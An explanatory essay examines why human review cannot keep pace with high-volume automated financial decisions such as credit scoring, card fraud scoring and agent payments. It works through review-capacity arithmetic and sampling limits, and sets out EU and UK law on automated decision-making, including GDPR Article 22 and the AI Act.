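# Residual risk in automated financial decisions that human oversight cannot reach at scale

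## How automated financial decisions are made and checked

Banks, lenders, insurers, payment firms and traders use software to make decisions that their staff once made by hand. An automated decision is a decision about a person, payment, claim or trade that software makes or effectively settles. Software effectively settles a decision when, for example, a clerk confirms whatever it recommends.

Institutions surround these systems with checks, but no set of checks is perfect. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an institution has applied all its controls. People disagree about whether some failures of automated systems are beyond any human review that could keep up with the systems' volume and speed. Some conclude that important decisions must stay within real human review, even if that makes them slower or fewer. Others would move oversight from single cases to the system as a whole.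 Still others think the institution should accept the remaining risk, declare it and pay for it.

### A credit application

For example, a person applies online for a loan of £10,000 (the figures here are invented). The lender's software records the applicant's stated income and fetches a credit reference agency's file, which lists existing debts, missed payments and the age of each account. A model that the lender's analysts built from the records of past borrowers turns these data into a score. The score is often an estimate of the probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and in this example it is 10%.

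The lender turns the score into a decision by choosing a threshold, based mostly on expected profit. If a repaid loan earns the lender £800 and a default costs it £6,000, the expected profit on an applicant with default probability *p* is 800(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*. That falls to zero when *p* is 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. A cautious lender might automatically approve everyone below 9%, automatically refuse everyone above 15%, and send the rest to a loan officer. An applicant at 16% would then get a refusal within seconds, without anyone at the lender looking at the file.

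People can intervene at several points. Staff choose the data, approve the model and set the two cut-offs, and each of those choices applies to thousands of later cases. The loan officer then reviews applications in the middle band. Afterwards, a refused applicant can complain, or an auditor can examine the file. In the United States, lenders have time for more human review, because Regulation B gives them 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. They automate because officers are expensive and customers like quick answers, so lenders could add more human review if they were willing to pay for it.

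### A card payment

A card payment leaves far less time for human review. When a shopper taps a card, the shop's bank sends a request across a card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer has to approve or decline the payment while the shopper waits at the till.

On the Mastercard network, Decision Intelligence gives the issuer a fraud score based on the context of the transaction, the cardholder's past behaviour and relationships between retailers, according to the company's product page, *Decision Intelligence*. A company announcement carried in FF News' *Mastercard supercharges consumer protection with gen AI* lists the inputs as account, purchase, merchant and device information, and says the newer version runs in under 50 milliseconds. Mastercard's *Transaction fraud decisioning for issuers* (2025) puts the volume at more than 143 billion transactions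 a year, an average of roughly 4,500 a second. AIToolly, a news aggregator summarising a VentureBeat article, reports peaks of up to 70,000 a second and says the whole trip from shopper to issuer typically takes less than 300 milliseconds.

The issuer then applies its own threshold. It approves a payment with a low score and declines one with a high score. For scores in between, it may ask for further proof, such as a passcode, which involves the customer but not a human reviewer.

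No bank employee can act within 300 milliseconds, but staff can set the threshold beforehand, and afterwards they can telephone the cardholder, freeze the card or refund a disputed payment. A stricter threshold stops more fraud but also more honest shoppers. Mastercard claimed that its newer model improves on both counts. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%* quotes the company's own "initial modeling", which showed an average gain of 20% in fraud detection, and reports that Mastercard also expected fewer false positives, meaning genuine payments wrongly marked as fraud.

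The network builds the score and the bank picks the cut-off. The bank's fraud team can change the cut-off in an afternoon, but it can't rebuild the score.

### Other uses

Banks also run software that compares customers' transactions with known patterns of money laundering and raises an alert when one matches. Investigators then review the alerts. They have time to do this because US rules generally give a bank 30 days from first detecting suspicious facts to file a report with the authorities. But investigators mostly see the transactions that triggered an alert. The software's decision not to flag a transfer is also automated, and usually nobody reviews it.

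Insurers use software to check claims against the policy, pay the simple ones and send the rest to a claims handler. Few claims need an answer in seconds, so their timing is closer to that of credit decisions than card payments.

In trading, conventional programs have for decades placed and cancelled orders in fractions of a second, following rules that people wrote in advance. Newer AI plays a smaller part in the decision to buy or sell. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that trading firms use AI systems with more autonomy mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

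The newest use is payment by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions, such as comparing prices, choosing a seller and paying, without approval of each step. The Bank of England points to open questions about who authorised such a payment, how to trace it and who is liable when it goes wrong. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's observation that AI systems are probabilistic, while payment systems usually need predictable and legally certain outcomes. These problems are harder to handle when payments are fast, and the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation requires an instant transfer in euros to reach the payee's account within ten seconds.

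### The forms of oversight

Case review means that a person examines one decision, before or after it takes effect. In its strictest version, called human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The loan officer in the middle band works this way. Whether such a person really takes part, with enough time, information and authority to change the result, is a separate legal question.

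With a human on the loop, the system acts alone while a person watches and can intervene. A trading supervisor with a switch that cancels all open orders is the standard example. This limits how long a failure lasts but does little about the orders that went out before the supervisor noticed it.

Many institutions also review samples of decisions. A lender might pull a few hundred files a month from tens of thousands and have an experienced underwriter decide them again. Samples reveal common errors well but often miss rare ones, because the few affected files usually fall outside the sample.

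Other staff monitor only totals, such as the shares of applications approved and payments declined, and weekly losses. If a bank normally declines 2% of card payments and the rate reaches 6% one morning, something has probably broken, and a chart will show it sooner than a file review would. But totals can hide errors that cancel out. If a model wrongly refuses a hundred good borrowers and wrongly accepts a hundred bad ones, the approval rate does not change. Monitoring totals is one part of system-level oversight, which also includes testing, fixed limits on what the system may do and the power to stop it.

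Finally, customers can appeal. Appeals cost the institution little, and customers often know facts that no database holds. But appeals work only when the customer notices the error and has a reason to object, which rules out mistakes in the customer's favour. A shopper whose card is declined at the till notices at once, but a borrower who got a higher interest rate than the facts justified may never find out.

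### How far automation has gone

The most detailed recent figures come from a joint survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They published the latest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), by the technology news site DIGIT, reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. The share was 75% in the 2024 edition and 58% in 2022, although the regulators warn that the samples differ.

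The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

| AI agents in UK financial firms, 2026 | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Use agents to support human decisions | 80% |
| Use agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Use agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Use agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material. Just 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of third-party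 systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 628 organisations, of which 352 are financial firms and the rest are AI vendors and regulators. The centre produced it with UK government support and partners including the Bank for International Settlements. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level; 57% were using or trialling it for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk modelling, and 52% for money-laundering and identity checks. More firms (55%) than regulators (42%) named loss of human oversight as a leading risk.

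The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, as Banking Dive reported. That implies about 58% of all firms, compared with the 2% in the British survey, probably because the surveys define autonomy differently. "Autonomy" can cover anything from an agent that follows a fixed rule to one that decides for itself what to do, and the British figure counts only the most autonomous end of that range.

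A more basic limit of all these surveys for studying oversight is that they count firms or systems, not decisions. In the 2024 British survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. But a card-fraud model that may approve or decline millions of payments a day counts as one use, and so does an experimental assistant that drafts emails. Software could therefore make most of an institution's decisions even if few of its systems are autonomous, and much of that software is ordinary scoring that a survey of agents would miss.

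The trend in financial firms' use of AI is clearer than its current extent. In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which examines AI's future in the sector, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

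### Inherent and residual risk

Risk managers distinguish an activity's inherent risk, which it would carry with no controls, from its residual risk, which remains with controls in place. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, at an average of £80 each (again, the numbers are invented). With no controls, the bank and its customers would lose £80,000 a day, which is the inherent risk. A fraud score blocks 700 of the fraudulent payments, and analysts and observant customers catch another 200 in time to recover the money. The remaining 100 cost £8,000 a day, which is the residual risk.

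The residual risk also includes any new risks that the controls themselves create. The fraud score, for example, blocks 2,000 honest payments a day. Most of those customers confirm by phone that the payment is theirs, and it goes through, but 200 give up and leave the shop without their goods.

The £8,000 is also only an estimate, based on the frauds that people eventually reported. It leaves out small false charges that cardholders never notice. Because it is an average, it is a poor guide to a day when a faulty update makes the score wrong for every customer at once.

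The bank could try to miss fewer frauds by hiring more analysts, buying a better model, or tightening the threshold and turning away more honest shoppers. These measures would surely catch some of them. Which frauds would still get through after the bank had applied all these checks, and could any number of human reviewers have caught them?

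## Why human review misses some failures at high volume

The argument that some failures lie beyond human review has five premises:

1. Software makes more decisions than the institution's reviewers can properly examine.
2. Some of those decisions are wrong.
3. No way of choosing cases for review puts all the wrong decisions in front of a reviewer.
4. Reviewers would fail to recognise or undo some wrong decisions even if they examined every case.
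5. The institution cannot hire enough reviewers to match its volume, or cut its volume and speed to suit its reviewers.

If all five are true, some failures will escape any human review that doesn't reduce the system's volume or speed. Most people accept that a busy bank's reviewers miss errors, but they disagree about whether the bank could catch them by hiring more people or making fewer decisions.

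*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) makes the strongest version of the argument: legal liability stays with people while economic pressure pushes the output of AI systems past the biological limit of human attention. Naito concludes that oversight then becomes a formality, and that limiting the output is the only way left to cap the losses. But the claim covers only fields where errors are very damaging and nobody can check correctness mechanically or statistically, which excludes much of finance. A card issuer, for example, can estimate from disputed payments how much fraud its software missed.

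### Review capacity

Suppose a financial group's software makes 10 million decisions a day, mostly on payments, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are wrong (all figures in this example are invented). A decision counts as wrong here if a competent person with all the relevant facts would have decided otherwise, so a loan to someone with a 5% chance of default isn't a mistake just because that borrower defaults.

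The group employs 100 reviewers. Each works seven hours a day and spends five minutes on a case, so each reviews 84 cases a day and the team reviews 8,400. This review capacity, the number of decisions reviewers can properly examine in a given time, covers fewer than one decision in a thousand.

The results depend heavily on which cases the team examines. They also depend on its catch rate, the share of wrong decisions shown to reviewers that they correct. The table assumes a catch rate of 60%, but only experiments can establish real rates. In "aimed" review, other software picks out suspicious cases, 10% of which were decided wrongly.

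| Kind of review | Reviewers | Wrong decisions met per day | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 8 | 5 | 9,995 |
| Aimed | 100 | 840 | 504 | 9,496 |
| Every decision | about 119,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general condition for real review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of decisions, *L* is the time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. In the example, *V* × *L* is about 833,000 hours a day and *C* is 700.

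Naito's formulas also show why managers who watch only the count of corrected errors can easily overlook an overload. If *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers detect, reviewers detect *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). If the group's volume doubles while its team stays the same, the team still corrects 504 errors a day with aimed review, but the number it misses rises from 9,496 to 19,496.

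Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if volume keeps growing faster than staff. Naito calculates that if an institution's reviewers can still cope and the load grows by 30% a year, doubling their number postpones the overload by 2.6 years. The paper's cases are patent offices, courts and academic peer review, and it has no measurements from banks. The best evidence it cites is a study of patent examiners, whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid.

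Five minutes a case is also a choice. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model how the chance of missing an error falls as review time *r* increases:

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−*κr*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance that an error remains without any review, *κ* is the reviewer's skill, and *p*∞ is the chance that it remains however long the review lasts. For a wrong decision, *p*₀ is 1. Suppose *p*∞ is 25% and reviewers catch 60% of errors in five minutes. The formula then gives a catch rate of 72% for ten minutes and 41% for two and a half. A team that halved its time per case would examine twice as many cases and, if the extra cases were just as likely to be wrong, would correct about 697 errors a day instead of 504. The team therefore has reason to hurry, even though each review becomes less likely to catch an error. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar result for queues: as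 work piles up, reviewers rationally let more outputs through unchecked and spend less time even on the risky ones.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that once AI agents write software changes much faster than people can verify them, approval abruptly becomes a ritual, and reviewers sign because an automated test has passed. Their argument is conceptual, with no data. The abruptness seems doubtful as a general rule, because 100 reviewers can still examine 8,400 cases properly if they don't have to sign the rest. But if all 10 million decisions needed a reviewer's signature, each reviewer would have a quarter of a second per decision. At that volume, requiring human approval of every decision would probably produce worse review than having people examine a modest sample.

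### Choosing which cases to examine

In the example, targeted review finds a hundred times as many errors as random review. Better selection could find even more. If the software flagged 100,000 cases that included all 10,000 errors, about 1,200 reviewers could check them and correct as many errors as 119,000 people reviewing every case.

Real flags are unlikely to be so complete. They usually come from the model's own uncertainty, large amounts or known patterns of fraud, so they tend to miss errors that the model makes confidently in ordinary-looking cases. It is therefore very plausible that no selection method finds every error, but this is an empirical premise, and its force varies from system to system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to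 review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. Accuracy alone did not show how much review each system needed, perhaps because one system's errors were easier to predict.

Targeted review can also miss new kinds of failure, because reviewers look where the institution already expects trouble. To find these failures, the group has to use some of its capacity to review random cases, which is a very slow way to detect a rare failure.

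### How long a rare failure can stay hidden

Suppose the software misreads the records of some customers who have recently changed their surnames, causing 1 wrong decision in 100,000, or 100 a day. A random daily sample of 8,400 decisions contains 0.084 of these errors on average, so the team takes about 12 days on average to encounter one, by which time the fault has affected about 1,200 people. If reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see, the team takes about 20 days on average to recognise one, and the fault has then affected about 2,000 people.

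It takes longer still to show that such a failure is absent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, and its derivation is short. If a failure strikes a share *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* independent cases contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the reviewers need a clean run so long that it would happen only 5% of the time if the failure were really that common:

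(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, the group needs 300,000 clean cases, which takes its whole team 36 days. If the fault was present and the review missed it by chance, it will have affected about 3,600 people by then.

Common failures are much easier to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that when a quarter of items are faulty, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item. The same chance of finding the surname fault would require about 460,000 cases. The number of cases needed grows roughly tenfold each time the failure becomes ten times rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds the same pattern with a different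 method. It considers a regulator who starts from even odds that an AI model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe one as a hundred times worse than a needless delay. That regulator would need at least 915 clean tests for a harm that occurs once in 100 uses, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000.

These numbers also assume that the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand and that the cases are independent. Under those conditions, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the exact formula to audit software that detects AI-written text, requires 2,995 clean cases to bound an error rate below 1 in 1,000. A bank violates the first condition if it stops sampling as soon as the results look good, and faults that occur in bursts violate the second.

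Reviewers must also be able to recognise the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch 60% of failures, the number of cases required in the example rises from 300,000 to 500,000. If they never recognise the failure, no number of apparently clean cases can rule it out.

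Random review is useful beyond its five corrections a day, because once a reviewer recognises one misread surname, an engineer can search the records for all the others. If only one in a hundred affected customers complains, the group gets about one complaint a day, and an alert complaints team could find the fault well before the reviewers do.

### Failures that more reviewers would not reach

Even 119,000 reviewers would leave 4,000 errors a day. Some of these happen because reviewers are tired or hurried, and better training might reduce them. A careful reviewer with plenty of time would still miss others, for five reasons.

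Some harm is visible only in totals. Suppose two groups of 10,000 applicants have the same finances, and a lender approves 80% of one and 77% of the other. The second group receives 300 more refusals, but each refused file may contain a believable reason, such as a short credit history. A reviewer who compared 100 files from each group would learn little, because chance alone typically moves the gap in samples of that size by about 6 percentage points.

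An applicant's file may not record which group they belong to. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, had to estimate borrowers' race and gender statistically before it could compare their treatment. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) examines whether pooled complaints could reveal unequal treatment, using data on about 183,000 refused mortgage applicants at three of the largest American lenders. An earlier analysis of the national mortgage data had found racial disparities in approvals that remained after controlling for applicants' finances. Each applicant knew only about their own refusal, so the disparity was visible only in the combined records.

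If a bank refuses an applicant, it also never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that an institution sees outcomes for only some of its decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and fair a credit model is for everyone who applies.

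More data of the same kind do not close the gap. Mansouri (2026) gives a simple proof in *Hidden Tails*, which can be illustrated with a lender that knows the outcomes for only a quarter of its applicants. Half of that quarter defaulted. An optimistic model predicts that everyone will repay, and a pessimistic one predicts that everyone will default, so each is wrong about half the applicants with known outcomes. If all the other applicants would have repaid, the optimistic model is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the pessimistic one about 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, those figures swap. The lender's records are identical in both cases, so no reviewer could tell from them which model is better.

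Mansouri then examined 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Repayment data exist for only 53,367 of them. Mansouri compared three credit models by their average error on the worst 5% of predictions. The model that looked best on issued loans came out worst when Mansouri estimated the errors for all applicants. That estimate relies on extrapolation, because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores in a range where LendingClub issued no loans. It shows that the ranking is fragile but doesn't establish which model is best.

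The error can sustain itself. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) describes how a bank that is reluctant to lend to a minority group never learns the group's true risk, so people in the group keep borrowing from more expensive lenders.

A lender can get some of the missing evidence by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse. Using the earlier invented figures (£800 profit on a repaid loan and a £6,000 loss on a default), lending to an applicant with a 16% chance of default costs £288 on average. A thousand such loans would cost about £288,000, or less if the model had overstated the risk. Choosing the cases carefully can reduce the cost. Mansouri hid some known loan outcomes, then compared ways of choosing which to recover. Recovering about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when a formula chose the cases, and 16% when they were chosen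 at random. But a refused applicant has no repayment record to recover, so a lender has to make the loan to find out whether it would be repaid.

Human review can also fail because there is too little time for each decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, lists among its conditions for effective human review that the time available for a decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. Card payments leave far too little time for a five-minute review. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help, because two people can't split one case and finish it in half the time. A later review can correct the error only if the bank can still undo the harm. If a fraudster has already withdrawn the money from an instant transfer, the bank may recover nothing, even if a reviewer identifies the fraud the next morning.

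Sometimes neither the model nor the reviewer has the evidence needed to catch a failure. Suppose a fraudster posing as a builder persuades a customer to pay a deposit. The customer uses her own phone and passcode, and the payment looks just like one to a real builder. A reviewer who sees the same record as the model will probably do no better, however long the review lasts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore also requires that the evidence be available at the point of decision. Here the customer has the evidence. A reviewer could phone her, but that would take much longer than five minutes and might still fail if the fraudster had coached her. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that an organisation loses this kind of contact when software replaces front-line staff, who can adapt to a customer's situation and use common sense.

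Finally, in a correlated failure, the same error affects many decisions or institutions at once because they share a model, data source or rule. The group's software makes about 6,900 decisions a minute. If a faulty data feed spoils 5% of them, that is about 350 errors a minute, or nearly 21,000 in an hour. Reviewers who sample decisions as they happen would see one of these errors within a minute or so, but correcting an hour's errors one by one would take the whole team two and a half days. To stop the errors, someone has to realise that they have one cause and switch off the feed. Correlated failures also make the rule of three less reliable, because 300,000 clean cases from last month are weak evidence about a feed that breaks today.

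The problem is harder when institutions buy scores from the same supplier. An applicant wrongly refused by one bank can normally try another, but if both banks use the same score, both may refuse. A reviewer at either bank would see a single applicant with a low score and nothing else unusual. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns of a related danger, that AI agents from different organisations can interact and cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

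### Three meanings of "cannot be reviewed"

When an institution says nobody can review its decisions, it may mean that review is impossible, that review costs too much, or that it has chosen not to review them.

Some checks are impossible however many case reviewers there are. No reviewer can study a card payment in 300 milliseconds, find a 3-point gap in approval rates by reading one file, or work out from an application how a refused borrower would have repaid. Other limits are set by law and could be changed. The European Union requires instant transfers to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a five-minute review beforehand, but legislators could lengthen that deadline.

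Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how much harm a wrong decision does to people. If a reviewer costs £160 a day, each five-minute review costs about £1.90. Among random cases, 0.1% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, so each review has a 0.06% chance of catching an error. Review then pays for itself only if correcting an error saves at least £3,200 or so on average. In the flagged pool, where 10% of decisions are wrong, the break-even saving is about £32. On these figures, reviewing every £4 coffee purchase isn't worthwhile, but reviewing every mortgage decision could be.

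Whether universal review is worth doing also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the lender £800 in lost profit and the applicant £5,000 because a house purchase falls through. The lender might reasonably call universal review too expensive if it counted only its own £800, but the review would be worth doing if both losses were included. Caetano and colleagues warn that organisations tend to underestimate risks when they have discretion in assessing them, a problem that came up in their discussions with risk and compliance staff.

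In many cases the institution could afford human review but has decided against it. An American lender that receives 2,000 applications a day could give each one five minutes of review with only 24 people, and it has weeks to reply. If it employs two reviewers and automatically refuses most of the applications they don't reach, those refusals go unexamined because of its staffing budget.

### Whether the scale is fixed

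The lender's case supports the most serious objection to the argument, which is that it takes the system's volume and speed as given. The argument concludes that some failures escape any review "compatible with the system's volume and speed", but an institution that automates before counting its reviewers will find that it has too few. Caetano and colleagues recommend asking whether an organisation should use AI for a task at all before asking how.

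Even some defenders of the argument limit it in this way. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito applies it only where anyone may submit work, so that volume can outgrow review. Where the institution controls its own caseload, Naito accepts that better supervision may keep pace. Romanchuk and Bondar's conditions include several that managers could change: nobody is responsible for whole batches of decisions, the organisation rewards speed over careful checking, and every decision needs its own approval. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting reviewers' workload, and slowing the system, pausing it or adding staff when the load exceeds that limit.

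The objection is strong for lending and much of insurance, where companies choose how many products to offer and how quickly to answer. It is weaker for card payments. An issuer can hold a few large or unusual payments, but its customers decide how often to shop, and it can't reduce its volume to 8,400 payments a day and still be useful to them. Slower decisions also harm customers whose legitimate payments are held for review.

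Reducing volume would do little about some of the failures that extra reviewers miss. A loan officer who decides ten applications a day never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem, and it doesn't depend on automation: research on it has used human judges' bail decisions as the main example. Reducing volume could even make unfair patterns harder to detect. A 3-point gap between two groups of 10,000 applicants is obvious in the totals, but the same gap between two groups of 100 would look like chance. Fewer people would be harmed, though, which is a good reason to start small.

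When volume far exceeds review capacity, case review will leave many errors uncorrected, and people can't prevent errors one at a time in payments that must finish in seconds. Neither limit means that a lender had to automate as much as it did. Case review also can't catch failures that no file reveals, but people can still address them in other ways. Analysts can compare approval rates, lenders can make experimental loans, and engineers can shut down a faulty feed.

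## The view that important decisions must stay within real human review

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman's mortgage application because a credit reference agency has mixed her up with a stranger who has the same name and several unpaid debts. She could prove the mistake in five minutes to anyone willing to look at her papers. On this view, the lender owes her a person who can understand the decision, listen to her and change the result. If the lender handles too many applications to offer this, it should handle fewer or answer more slowly.

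The argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than software. The lender might truthfully reply that its model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did. That is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't help her, because the mistake is in her file and there is no way to report it to the model.

The lender also cannot easily blame its volume, since the 24 reviewers in the earlier example could cover 2,000 applications a day for about £1.90 per application. Another argument for human review is that if every wrong refusal takes up an officer's time, the lender has a reason to fix the model. Otherwise its reason is much weaker, because most of the harm falls on the applicant.

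The view is hardest to defend for small, fast decisions. Nobody can check a card payment while the shopper waits, and few people would give up card payments to get human review. Defenders of the view therefore limit it to important decisions. Much of the law in this area concerns which decisions are important enough and what counts as a person taking part in them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal idea that important decisions need human review to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing. A European directive of 1995 extended the idea beyond the courts. Since May 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

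Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The mortgage refusal is therefore covered, but a declined card at a coffee shop almost certainly isn't.

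"Solely" is the easiest condition in Article 22 to exploit, because a lender could have a clerk click to approve every automated decision and claim that a human was involved. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines they adopted in 2017. Rijo reports that the authorities required meaningful involvement, "not a token review". They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the applicant never objects.

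An institution may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

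The contract exception makes the rule weaker than the word "prohibition" suggests. A lender that can show automation is necessary can refuse an application without anyone looking at it, as long as it provides a reviewer to applicants who ask. The authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly in their guidelines, but one of their examples is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and can't practically sift them by hand. High volume can therefore justify automation, rather than require an institution to make fewer decisions. A lender that could review all its applications with 24 staff would have a much weaker case than that employer.

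The European Commission has proposed loosening the rule. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let automation count as "necessary" even where a person could make the same decision. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet agreed its own. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

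In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how the company's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their income from Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

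Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." "First" means that the review must come before the decision takes effect, for all drivers and not just those who complain. Uber has appealed, so a court may still disagree. A bank that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud does something similar, although laws on fraud and money laundering may give it an exception that Uber lacked.

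### When a credit score is itself the decision

In lending, one company often calculates the credit score and another decides whether to lend. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, for details of the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights it gave to different facts, and it argued that the banks made the decisions.

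The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the bank couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

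This is probably the most useful ruling so far for people who want real human review, because it is based on what determines the outcome rather than who signs the letter. Having a bank officer sign each refusal doesn't solve the problem if the officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

But the ruling doesn't guarantee that any one person can fix the applicant's problem. In the mortgage example, the bank's loan officer can approve the loan but can't correct the mixed-up file. That takes an employee of the credit reference agency, so the applicant may have to persuade both.

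It is also unclear how much reliance counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses 97% of applicants below a certain score presumably relies on it strongly, but a bank that refuses 60% would be much harder to judge. Even a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the bank's staff aren't thinking, because a careful officer will usually agree with an accurate score.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The list exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it leaves out the fraud scores used for card payments.

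Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Under Article 26, the institution that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

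None of this requires a person to approve each loan. Article 14 lets the form of oversight vary with the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a lender could probably comply with a human on the loop. The article gives only partial support to the view that each important decision needs human review, because it makes intervention possible but does not ensure that someone will intervene in a case like that of the woman with the mixed-up file.

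Lenders also have longer to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley, a law firm, explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

The same regulation also exempts systems already in use before the new date from these rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore install a credit model in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. Lenders do update their models as borrowers and the economy change, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on whether regulators treat a routine update as a significant change. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

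### The United Kingdom's more permissive rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

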